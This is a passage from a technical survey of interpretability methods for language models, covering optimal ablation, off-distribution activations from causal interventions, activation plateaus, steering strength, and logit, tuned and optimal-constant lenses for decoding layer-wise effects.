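Optimal ablation is the method Li and Janson used to find the least damaging constant in the experiment described earlier. Let M(x) be the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x; a) its output with the component fixed at a, and L a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The replacement is

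a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the prompts of a task.

No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt does less damage on average than the constant a*. This covers zero and mean ablation directly. It also covers resample ablation, whose average damage is an average over constants that are each at least as damaging as a*. The proof doesn't cover added noise, because the original value plus noise still carries information about the prompt, so the component is only partly removed.

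The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson ranked the components by measured importance under each ablation method. They compared these rankings with the ranking from a reference ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different random names and so keeps almost everything else the same. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.91 for optimal constants, about 0.83 for the mean and resampling, and 0.59 for zero.

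However, a* need not be a natural value, since the search rewards low damage and doesn't measure distance from ordinary activations. In the example above, fixing a at 3 would keep the neuron silent on both French and English prompts, even though (3, 1) matches no prompt at all. The constant also depends on the task and on L, so a researcher has to search again for each new task. (The same constants can serve to decode intermediate layers, as the next section explains.)

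### How far common methods move activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how often interventions push activations outside their natural range. They began with a geometric argument. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r, and two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to its centre. Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc.

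Swapping coordinates between activations can produce a point outside the original set for almost any shape of set. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps always stay inside a set only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. The only convex shape that meets this condition is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. So if features are correlated, enough swaps will produce an off-distribution activation.

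They then examined three methods in real language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct in 100 contexts, at four token positions and at every layer.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rewritten vector is only approximately equal to the original. They compared 2,000 such reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural vectors.
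- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns an invertible linear map, after which a hypothesised variable should occupy a few coordinates. It copies those coordinates from one prompt's activation into another's and maps the result back. They compared 1,000 of the resulting vectors with natural ones.

Grant and colleagues measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one set of vectors would have to move to coincide with another. For all three methods, the changed activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This was true even of mean-difference patching, which moves every activation along a single direction and often changes behaviour as intended. Whether the divergence matters depends on how later layers process the changed activations, so Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid.

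### When the divergence matters

Divergence is harmless if it does not change the output of the next computation. Suppose the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a stray vector v with Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh. Divergence can also be harmless in a nonlinear network. If later layers depend only on the sign of a feature, changing the feature from 2 to 5 has no effect, even in a context where it would never naturally equal 5.

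Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on what the researcher claims. An off-distribution vector might leave the final output unchanged but alter the computation two layers later. The divergence would then be harmless for a claim about the final output, but not for one about that layer. Grant and colleagues therefore doubt that any list of harmless divergences could hold for every claim.

In the harmful cases, an intervention activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. One example is a network of three units that chooses class A if the units' combined output is positive. Its two natural inputs of class A activate unit 1 and unit 2 respectively, and its two of class B activate no units. Adding the mean difference between the classes makes the network classify both B inputs as A, so the intervention looks completely successful. But for one of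 them, the classification changes through unit 3, which none of the natural inputs activates. A researcher who saw only the output could wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this pathway to recognise class A.

One possible fix is to project the altered activation onto the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. This turns off unit 3, and the intervention no longer changes the decision. But the projection also reverses the other successful intervention, which had used unit 1 as a natural class-A input does. Both altered activations project to the average of the two class-A activations, which the network doesn't assign to class A. A point between natural activations can itself be unnatural, so projecting onto it can remove genuine effects.

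Hidden pathways can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A when a separate context signal is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. On natural inputs, the signal cannot produce class C at any strength below 1. Testing the intervention only with a weak signal would miss the switch to class C.

The remedy Grant and colleagues propose is to train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. For each intervention, they average natural activations that already have the values the intervention is supposed to produce. If ĥ is the altered activation and c is that average, the penalty is

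½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c).

They added a weighted version of this penalty to the usual DAS objective, which rewards only the intended change in behaviour. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic ten-class problem, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy rose only from 99.7 to 99.9 per cent. Because accuracy was nearly perfect in both cases, measuring it could not have revealed the divergence.

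Less divergence also went with better transfer. When the map was trained on one group of classes and tested on another, divergence during training explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the new classes across 30 training runs. This is good evidence that divergence can matter, but it comes from a small synthetic network. The penalty also requires labelled natural examples of the intended result, and a small change in activations can still trigger a hidden pathway.

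### Right answers through the wrong pathway

To test whether researchers could detect hidden pathways if they existed, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four models (GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B). The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. The planted units were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' behaviour, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on these units by switching them off again.

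Measuring how far the altered activation is from natural ones failed badly at detecting such cases. Liu and Chen scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local plane through its neighbours scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, probably because the planted pathways let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needed a larger one.

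Examining the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while limiting each later MLP neuron at the last position to the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This measure scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons had left their normal range. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, as with (1, 3) in the earlier example, scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped on some tasks, but none was reliable on all tasks.

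The same test gave fairly reassuring results on unmodified models. At most 0.8 per cent of successes depended on out-of-range neurons for patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, but the figure was about 30 per cent for verb agreement in Qwen2.5 7B when DAS could not use the main directions in which activations vary. However, the test caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range, so hidden pathways of that kind could be common in ordinary models and go undetected.

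Methods that search for an intervention deserve the most suspicion. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes worked mainly through those pathways. Gradient descent found any route that changed the answer, whether or not the model normally used it. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5 per cent, but DAS then succeeded less often. The same concern plausibly applies to any search guided only by the output, including the search for an optimal ablation constant.

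### Plateaus around natural activations

Some off-distribution changes hardly affect the output. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the residual stream of GPT-2 small towards random directions, keeping its length constant, before the second layer and at the last token of short passages from the web. The KL divergence from the original prediction hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and then it rose. This flat stretch was missing when they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Real activations seem to sit on plateaus where later layers absorb small changes, although Heimersheim cautions that there may be a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on artificial input.

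Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar behaviour in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", and recorded their activations A and B after the first layer. Then they replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1 and measured how far the final layer's activations moved from their original values. For dissimilar prompts, these activations hardly moved at first as α increased, changed abruptly somewhere in the middle, and then hardly moved again. For similar prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, they changed at a nearly steady rate.

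They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jump became sharper in larger models and as training progressed, while untrained models showed an almost straight line. They interpret this to mean that training divides the space into stable regions where the model makes similar predictions. They saw the same pattern in several other model families but not in Gemma.

The number of layers after the intervention matters a great deal. *Activation plateaus*, a report on a 2025 research fellowship, describes the same kind of interpolation in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, measured at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary a little more. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without normalisation still had plateaus, so rescaling alone cannot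 be the cause.

The MLPs' derivatives suggest an explanation, because they were larger near the boundary than on the plateaus and their effects roughly multiply from layer to layer. If each of 20 layers shrank a small difference by a fifth, about 1 per cent of it would remain at the end, whereas enlarging it by a fifth at each layer would make it 38 times as large. Real layers are less uniform, but a modest tendency to shrink or enlarge differences at each layer could still produce a plateau with a steep edge. The correction by neighbouring layers described in the previous section might contribute, but GPT-2 has plateaus without that general pattern.

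The direction of a change might matter as well as its size. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved early activations of GPT-2 small, which typically have a length of about 56, in steps of 0.5. On average, the final layer changed fastest after 41 steps towards another real activation, and after 52 steps towards a random vector with mean and covariance matching those of real activations. A possible explanation is that differences between real activations follow the features that later layers respond to.

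In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from one activation towards another also subtracts part of the original activation, and that subtraction has a strong effect of its own. They therefore used the difference between two activations unrelated to the original. In tests on about 2 million tokens, these real differences had almost the same average effect as random ones with matching covariance. Both had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random. This gap seems to come mostly from real activations varying much more in some directions than in others, which uniformly random directions don't reflect. Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in his earlier result on directions.

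### Steering: too weak or too strong

These plateaus make it hard to choose a steering strength when the intervention is many layers before the output. A weak vector may leave the activation on its original plateau, where later layers dampen its effect. A strong vector may move the activation into another stable region, but it may also produce activations that no text produces, making the model's writing incoherent. Since plateaus are flatter and their edges sharper when more layers follow, the range of useful strengths could be narrower for early interventions. However, the experiments on GPT-2 Large interpolated between prompts, so they do not test this directly.

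Steering experiments show a trade-off between the strength of the intended effect and the quality of the text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes using 224 combinations of steering vector and strength to try to make a model's prose calmer or stormier. The added vector was between 5 and 50 per cent as long as the average residual stream at its layer. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but the high strengths also made the text less coherent. Steering from calm to stormy was easier than the reverse, so the same strength may not work equally well in both directions. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering on toxicity, fear and sadness levelled off as strength increased, while repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) became much worse.

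Off-distribution activations may not cause all of this damage. A vector that pushes the model towards one concept could also cause repetition simply because the model keeps writing about that concept. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which an activation becomes less valid as it moves away from the natural ones, but the paper assumes this decline instead of measuring it.

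Some newer methods try to avoid the dilemma by following the shape of the natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a curve, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. A straight line between two days' activations leaves the natural region, while a curve fitted through the activations for all the days stays near it. Steering along the curve gave outputs more like the model's normal ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, on activations and uses it to pull steered activations back towards natural ones. As in the three-unit network, pulling an activation back can also undo part of the intended effect, so researchers need to measure both how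 close the activation is to natural ones and how much of the effect remains.

### Telling a real effect from damage

The simplest check is to measure how much an intervention changes an activation's length and direction, and compare this with the normal variation between prompts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports these measurements for three kinds of intervention on Gemma 3. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Among natural activations at the same positions, the middle 90 per cent of pairs had length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11 and cosines between 0.997 and 1. The altered activations' length ratios are within the natural range. Their cosines are less conclusive, since a value of 0.992 would be above the paper's bound but outside the natural range. When natural activations are this similar to each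 other, they probably share a large common component, and a change in anything else will barely affect the cosine.

Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activations takes more work and can reveal unusual combinations. A large distance is a reason to investigate further, but Liu and Chen found that a small one doesn't show that the model used its normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues suggest isolating the part of the change that leaves the local natural region and adding only that part to other natural activations. If that part changes the output there, it isn't harmless. When Liu and Chen tried this on their planted pathways, the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, so this test isn't conclusive either.

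Random directions provide the size-matched control mentioned earlier. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a random vector to an OLMo model lowered the rate at which its stories took a social turn by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The chosen direction had a much larger effect. At the first strength, it raised the rate by 23.7 points relative to the random vector with one sign and lowered it by 17.8 with the other. If the researchers had compared only with no steering, they would have counted some general disturbance as part of the effect. A single random vector may be unrepresentative. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, uses ten at each strength. The vectors should also match the covariance of real activations, because uniformly random ones are too weak a comparison. Earlier researchers had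 found the puzzling result that reconstructions from sparse autoencoders did far more damage than uniformly random changes of the same size. Most of that gap disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim used matched directions.

Finally, a dose-response curve plots the effect against the strength of the intervention, ideally next to measures of damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks the size of the change in the activation, the length of the reply, and how improbable the reply is to the unsteered model. If P is the unsteered model's probability for each token y(t) given the preceding text, the last of these is

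H = −(1/T) · sum over t = 1 … T of log P(y(t)).

The researchers compare H with its value for replies written without steering. Reply length can be just as informative. One method of steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, while two others did not make them longer than normal.

Researchers should choose the strength on one set of prompts and test it on another, as in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, because choosing the best strength after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. An effect is more convincing if it appears before H rises sharply and reverses when the vector's sign is flipped. It doesn't have to grow smoothly with strength, because an activation crossing from one stable region to another would produce a flat curve followed by a jump. If H stays near normal across the jump, the model has probably switched to a different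 but coherent prediction, whereas damage is more likely if H jumps too.

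## Decoding the model's prediction at each later layer

The checks at the end of the previous section mostly measure how an intervention changes the text the model writes. They can show that an effect is weaker than expected, but not which layers weakened it. To find out, researchers convert the residual stream after each later layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the model stopped there, and measure how much the intervention changed that prediction. Such a decoder is called a lens, and the sequence of predictions is called the prediction trajectory.

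### The procedure

For an intervention at layer l of a model with L layers, there are four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt unchanged. Save the residual stream h(m) after every layer m from l to L, and decode each one.
2. Run the model again with the intervention and let every later layer recompute. Save and decode the altered streams h′(m).
3. At each layer, subtract the first decoded value from the second. This is the layer-wise effect E(l, m), with the decoded logit difference as q.
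4. Compare the resulting curve with its last point, the total effect E(l, L).

Researchers usually decode the last token position, where the model predicts the next word, but they can decode any position from the intervention onwards. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer that shows the decoded predictions on a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. When the user edits a cell, the model recomputes everything that depends on it, and the viewer shades the cells that changed. This takes 4 to 6 seconds on a laptop for Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google. Attention heads don't read from later tokens, so nothing to the left of the edited token can change, and a difference there would point to a bug.

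A logit difference compares only two tokens. To catch changes they did not expect, researchers can compute the KL divergence between the two decoded distributions at each layer. They can also decode the vector h′(m) − h(m) to get a ranked list of the words that the change promotes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) applies this method to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original, to look for hidden behaviours that someone has trained into the fine-tuned model.

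### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed the simplest decoder, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the model's own last steps to an intermediate layer:

LogitLens(h(m)) = W · norm(h(m)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W is the output map. As Li and Janson note, this is equivalent to zero-ablating every layer after m.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that an intermediate vector should contain a readable prediction. At each layer of Pythia 6.9B, it compares the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream with the direction in which a small change to the stream would increase the model's prediction error fastest. The cosine between the two was negative at least 95 per cent of the time at every layer, so nearly every update improves the prediction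 a little. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size. This is far more than chance would produce in so many dimensions, but most of what a layer adds still lies in other directions, and a lens that decodes only the next token may miss it.

When the measure is a logit difference, the logit lens has a convenient link to the direct and compensatory effects defined earlier. Suppose we keep the divisor of the normalisation fixed. Let c(k) be the amount that layer k adds to the score in the unaltered run, and c′(k) the amount it adds after the intervention. Then

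E(l, m) = DE + sum over k = l+1 … m of [c′(k) − c(k)].

The curve starts at the direct effect, and each step is one layer's response. By the last layer, the steps add up to the whole compensatory effect. In the three-layer example from the first section, the two steps were 3 and 0.2. The ordinary logit lens divides each layer's vector by its own size, so its steps match the layers' contributions only approximately.

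### Where the logit lens goes wrong

Over a large body of text, an unbiased lens would give each word the same average probability as the model does. Belrose and colleagues measured the bias of the logit lens as the KL divergence between the lens's average probabilities and the model's. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, by only 0.0068 bits.

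Subtracting one run's logits from the other's removes much of this bias. If the lens adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" in both runs, the 2 cancels. This doesn't work for probabilities. If the lens gives nearly all the probability to a few favoured words, the probability of "Paris" may be close to zero in both runs, and the difference will then be almost zero too.

Drift is the more serious fault here because it does not cancel. The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer represents "Paris" along the same direction as the last layer, but nothing in a transformer requires this. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, only the last layers have to match the output map, and earlier layers can use whatever directions suit the layers that read them. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the residual stream (how much it varies in each direction, and which entries vary together) between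 layers of Pythia 12B. The covariances differed more the further apart the layers were. They could see this only after removing two entries that appear at layer 4, whose enormous variance dominates the comparison.

Zahedi and colleagues measured the mismatch for individual words. They compared the output map's direction for a word with the direction at an earlier layer that, on average, most raises the word's final score. The Jacobian lens, covered in a later section, uses the second direction. Averaged over 203 words in Gemma, the cosine between the two directions was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. An intervention at layer 8 could therefore strongly affect the answer while hardly changing the logit lens's output at that layer.

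The logit lens barely works on some models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. Belrose and colleagues show a passage where its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21 of 32. Nostalgebraist had tried to make the lens work on GPT-Neo models by running the model's last layer on the intermediate vector before decoding, but this only partly succeeded.

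### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, puts a learned correction before the logit lens:

TunedLens(h(m)) = LogitLens(A(m)·h(m) + b(m)).

Each layer has its own matrix A(m) and vector b(m). The matrix translates the layer's directions into those of the last layer. The vector stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, which the logit lens treats as zero. If p(x) is the model's final distribution on text x, training chooses A(m) and b(m) to minimise

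the average over x of KL( p(x) ‖ TunedLens(h(m)) ).

The model's own weights stay fixed during training. Training used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Each lens is trained to match the model's prediction rather than the next word in the text, so learning facts that are absent from the model doesn't reduce the lens's training loss.

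The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and more accurate on every model family tested, including those on which the logit lens had failed. A map trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers. In Pythia 12B, it worked less well the more the two layers' covariances differed (a rank correlation of −0.78), as we would expect if the map mainly corrects for drift.

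When the divisor is fixed, b(m) adds the same amount to the logit difference in both runs, so it cancels when we subtract one run from the other. The benefit for layer-wise effects therefore comes from A(m), which can pick up a change in a direction that the output map does not respond to.

### Do the lens and the model respond to the same changes?

A lens can predict the model's output well from features that the model never uses. Some interventions would then change the lens's predictions without changing the model's output. Belrose and colleagues devised two tests for this problem.

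The first is causal basis extraction. Let f be the lens, and let r(h, v) be the residual stream h after erasing direction v, which means setting the component of h along v to its average value. The influence of v on the lens is

I(v) = the average over h of KL( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)) ).

An optimiser searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The researchers then erase each of these directions from the real model, let the remaining layers recompute, and measure how much the output changes.

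At layer 18 of the 24 layers in Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be partly because the researchers erased each direction at all token positions at once. The model's later attention heads can bring in changes from other positions, while a lens uses only the hidden state at the position it decodes.

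Even a perfect correlation would leave open whether the lens and the model change in the same way. Erasing a direction might make the lens favour "Rome" and the model favour "London". The second test, stimulus-response alignment, therefore compares what happens to each token. The stimulus s(v) is the change in the log probability that the lens gives to token v, and the response r(v) is the change in the model's final log probability for the same token. After subtracting the average from each,

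alignment = Σ p(v)·s(v)·r(v) / √( Σ p(v)·s(v)² × Σ p(v)·r(v)² ),

where p(v), the model's original probability for the token, serves as a weight in both the averages and the sums. This is a weighted correlation that runs from −1 to 1, in which rare tokens count for little.

Belrose and colleagues applied this test at each layer of Pythia 160M. At one token position at a time, they replaced the activation's components along the layer's ten most influential directions with values from other text. The alignment rose with depth, as expected, because fewer layers remained to change the result. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

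These results support using a lens to see which way an intervention pushes the prediction. They offer less support for using it to estimate how much of the effect will reach the output, because a correlation doesn't measure size. If the output changed in the same pattern as the decoded prediction but only a tenth as much, the alignment would still be 1. In both tests, the researchers also decoded the layer at which they intervened, whereas most of the decoding in the four-step procedure happens several layers later, after the model has processed the change.

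### The optimal-constant lens

Li and Janson built a third lens from the least damaging constants described in the previous section. To decode layer m, they run the rest of the model as usual, including the later MLPs, but replace the output of every later attention layer at the last token position with one of these constants. Only attention can bring in information from other positions, so the result shows what the model could predict from the information already at the last position.

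The optimal-constant lens has far fewer parameters to learn than the tuned lens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 entries, it learns at most 77,000 parameters for each layer, compared with about 2.6 million for the tuned lens. It was still more accurate. Its divergence from the model's output fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, while the tuned lens's divergence never fell that low, even at the last layer.

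Li and Janson also repeated the two causal tests, using a quicker way to find influential directions. The first test correlates the size of the change in the lens's output with the size of the change in the model's output, and the second compares the directions of those changes. The optimal-constant lens scored better than the tuned lens on both tests at every layer. It did so across five kinds of intervention: adding a random vector, adding a vector along an influential direction, erasing a random direction, erasing an influential direction, and swapping in values from other text along 100 influential directions.

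The later MLPs probably explain much of this. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes heads whose output starts to favour the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Unlike the optimal-constant lens, which runs the real MLPs, the logit lens and the tuned lens can't reproduce an MLP's computation, so they make such a head look much like one that does nothing.

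This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know where compensation happens. In the Chinchilla model, late MLPs made up for much of an ablation by erasing less than usual. An optimal-constant lens applied just after the ablated layer would already include that response, so its curve would start near the final value and stay flat. The logit lens is cruder, but its curve would recover at the layers where the MLPs respond. The optimal-constant lens is probably better for predicting the output, but the logit lens is also worth checking when trying to locate the compensation.

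### Five curves from an invented example

Suppose a 24-layer model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a researcher alters the last token's residual stream after layer 6. The table shows made-up values for the decoded score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".

| | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | Layer 24 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered run | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
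| Altered run | −2.5 | −1.7 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Change | −3.0 | −2.7 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.9 |

The intervention lowers the score by 3.0 at first and by 0.9 at the output, so 30 per cent of the effect remains. At layer 12 the altered run still favours "Rome", but the model answers "Paris".

Here the effect decays gradually. Other interventions could produce very different curves:

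| Pattern | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | Layer 24 (output) | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | −3.0 | −3.1 | −2.9 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.9 | 97% |
| Gradual decay | −3.0 | −2.7 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 30% |
| Sudden cancellation | −3.0 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 10% |
| Late onset | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −2.4 | undefined |
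| Erratic change | −3.0 | 1.2 | −2.0 | 2.6 | −0.8 | 1.9 | −1.5 | 50% |

An effect that persists has reached the output without much net change, but the later layers may not have used it. Zahedi and colleagues added the output map's direction for a word, scaled to the length of the activation, at the last position in Gemma. From around layer 7, this made the word the top prediction in at least 90 per cent of cases. The added vector seems to travel along the residual connections to the output almost unchanged, so the model predicts the word without the later layers computing anything from it. The curve can also be flat because some layers reduce the effect and others increase it by about the same amount.

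The decoded effect of an intervention can decay gradually even if no later layer corrects it. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, and the normalisation divides by its length. If the stream doubles in length between layers 6 and 24, a change that no layer has touched will look half as large at layer 24. Gradual decay can also occur because many layers each correct the intervention a little. Decoding every layer with the same divisor distinguishes these explanations. If the curve then becomes flat, no layer was correcting the intervention.

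Sudden cancellation is the most informative pattern for locating compensation, since it points to layers 16 to 18. The unaltered run helps identify the kind of compensation. These layers normally raise the score from 3.0 to 4.5. With the intervention they raise it from 0.1 to 4.1, which is 2.5 more than usual, so they seem to be replacing what was lost. If they had normally lowered the score and now lowered it less, reduced erasure would be the better explanation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search further. It applies the logit lens twice in each layer, before attention and before the MLP, to find where a model that is counting characters suppresses the correct answer. The curve doesn't show whether the cancelling layers removed the information or only stopped it from affecting these two words.

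The decoded prediction can also change a lot late in the model without any intervention. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models a classification task with wrongly labelled examples in the prompt. The accuracy of the decoded predictions peaked in an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, so the early peak would have been a poor guide to the models' answers.

A delay before the decoded prediction changes has at least two possible causes. The information may be at another token position until an attention head copies it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of Russia and replaced the activation at "Russia" with the one from a prompt about Japan. Doing this at any layer up to 21 changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo". From layer 22 the answer stayed "Moscow", because attention had already copied the country to later positions. An edit to that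 token at layer 6 could therefore leave the prediction at the last position unchanged for about 15 layers. Or the information may be at the right position from the start, but in a form that the lens cannot decode. An initially unchanged prediction is therefore only weak evidence that an intervention has had no effect yet. Decoding more positions and trying a second lens can help distinguish the two causes.

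Erratic curves are usually a reason to distrust the measurement. They may come from a lens that works badly on this model, from noise in a single prompt, or from activations so unusual that later layers respond unpredictably. If the unaltered trajectory is equally erratic, the lens is probably the cause. The surviving share of 50 per cent in the table means very little, because one layer more or less could change its sign.

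The share of the effect that survives is undefined when the initial effect is zero and enormous when it is close to zero. Rushing and Nanda's repair percentages had the same problem. When combining many prompts, it is safer to average the initial and final effects separately, then divide the final average by the initial average.

All five curves are also limited because an intervention may change both the decoded prediction at layer 15 and the output without the first change causing the second. Zahedi and colleagues found that a lens can show information the model doesn't use. In questions like "the capital of the state containing Dallas", a lens could read "Texas" both at the token "Dallas" and at the answer position. Replacing "Texas" at the token "Dallas" could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time, but the model did not use "Texas" at the answer position. An intervention could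 therefore change what a lens shows at the answer position without changing the answer. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model relies on may never be among a lens's top predictions.

### When a lens anticipates the answer

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to predict the model's final output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call this training objective "correlational rather than causal". They found that when a prompt required reasoning that the model never wrote out, the tuned lens often showed the answer but not the intermediate steps. They considered it less useful than the logit lens for studying internal computation, even though it predicts the output better.

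Because a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, it can hide compensation when used to measure layer-wise effects. In the earlier example, one component adds 1 to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. This happens on ordinary text, so a tuned lens can learn to count the first contribution as only 0.3. If a researcher then ablates the first component, the logit lens shows a drop of 1 that shrinks to 0.3 after the later component, while the tuned lens may show a drop of 0.3 from the beginning. Both curves end at the correct value, but the tuned lens's curve doesn't show that the later component responded.

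The tuned lens should be less misleading about compensation that ordinary text never triggers. If a backup head acts only when another head fails, the lens can't have learned the backup head's response in training, so it would show the full loss until the layer where the backup head acts. So if the logit lens shows a recovery and the tuned lens doesn't, the recovery may be a routine correction that the model makes anyway.

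Correlations in the training text can cause a different error. Suppose the last position contains a trace of the topic "France", and a later attention head copies "Paris" from earlier in the prompt. The tuned lens can learn to infer "Paris" from "France". Erasing the trace would then change the decoded prediction but not the model's answer, because the head would still copy "Paris". Li and Janson raise this possibility as a reason to test lenses causally.

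The second part of the objection is that Belrose and colleagues fitted the tuned lens to unaltered activations, while the procedure applies it to altered ones. Apart from the normalisation, the lens is linear in the activation, so doubling an added vector doubles its decoded effect, but the effect on the model's output need not double. On the plateaus described in the previous section, the output hardly changes at first as an intervention grows, while a lens at the intervened layer could show a steadily growing effect.

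The causal tests address part of this objection. If the tuned lens relied heavily on features the model doesn't use, causal basis extraction should have found directions that influence the lens strongly but the model only a little. It found none at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The lens also still works after moderate changes to a network. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA 13B fine-tuned for chat. On ordinary text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of conversations there was no significant difference.

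However, these interventions were mild. Erasing a direction sets it to an average value, and resampling uses values that the model produced on other text. A strong steering vector may move the activation much further from those the lens was trained on, and we can't infer much about how the lens will behave there from a good score on mild interventions.

### Checking a decoded effect

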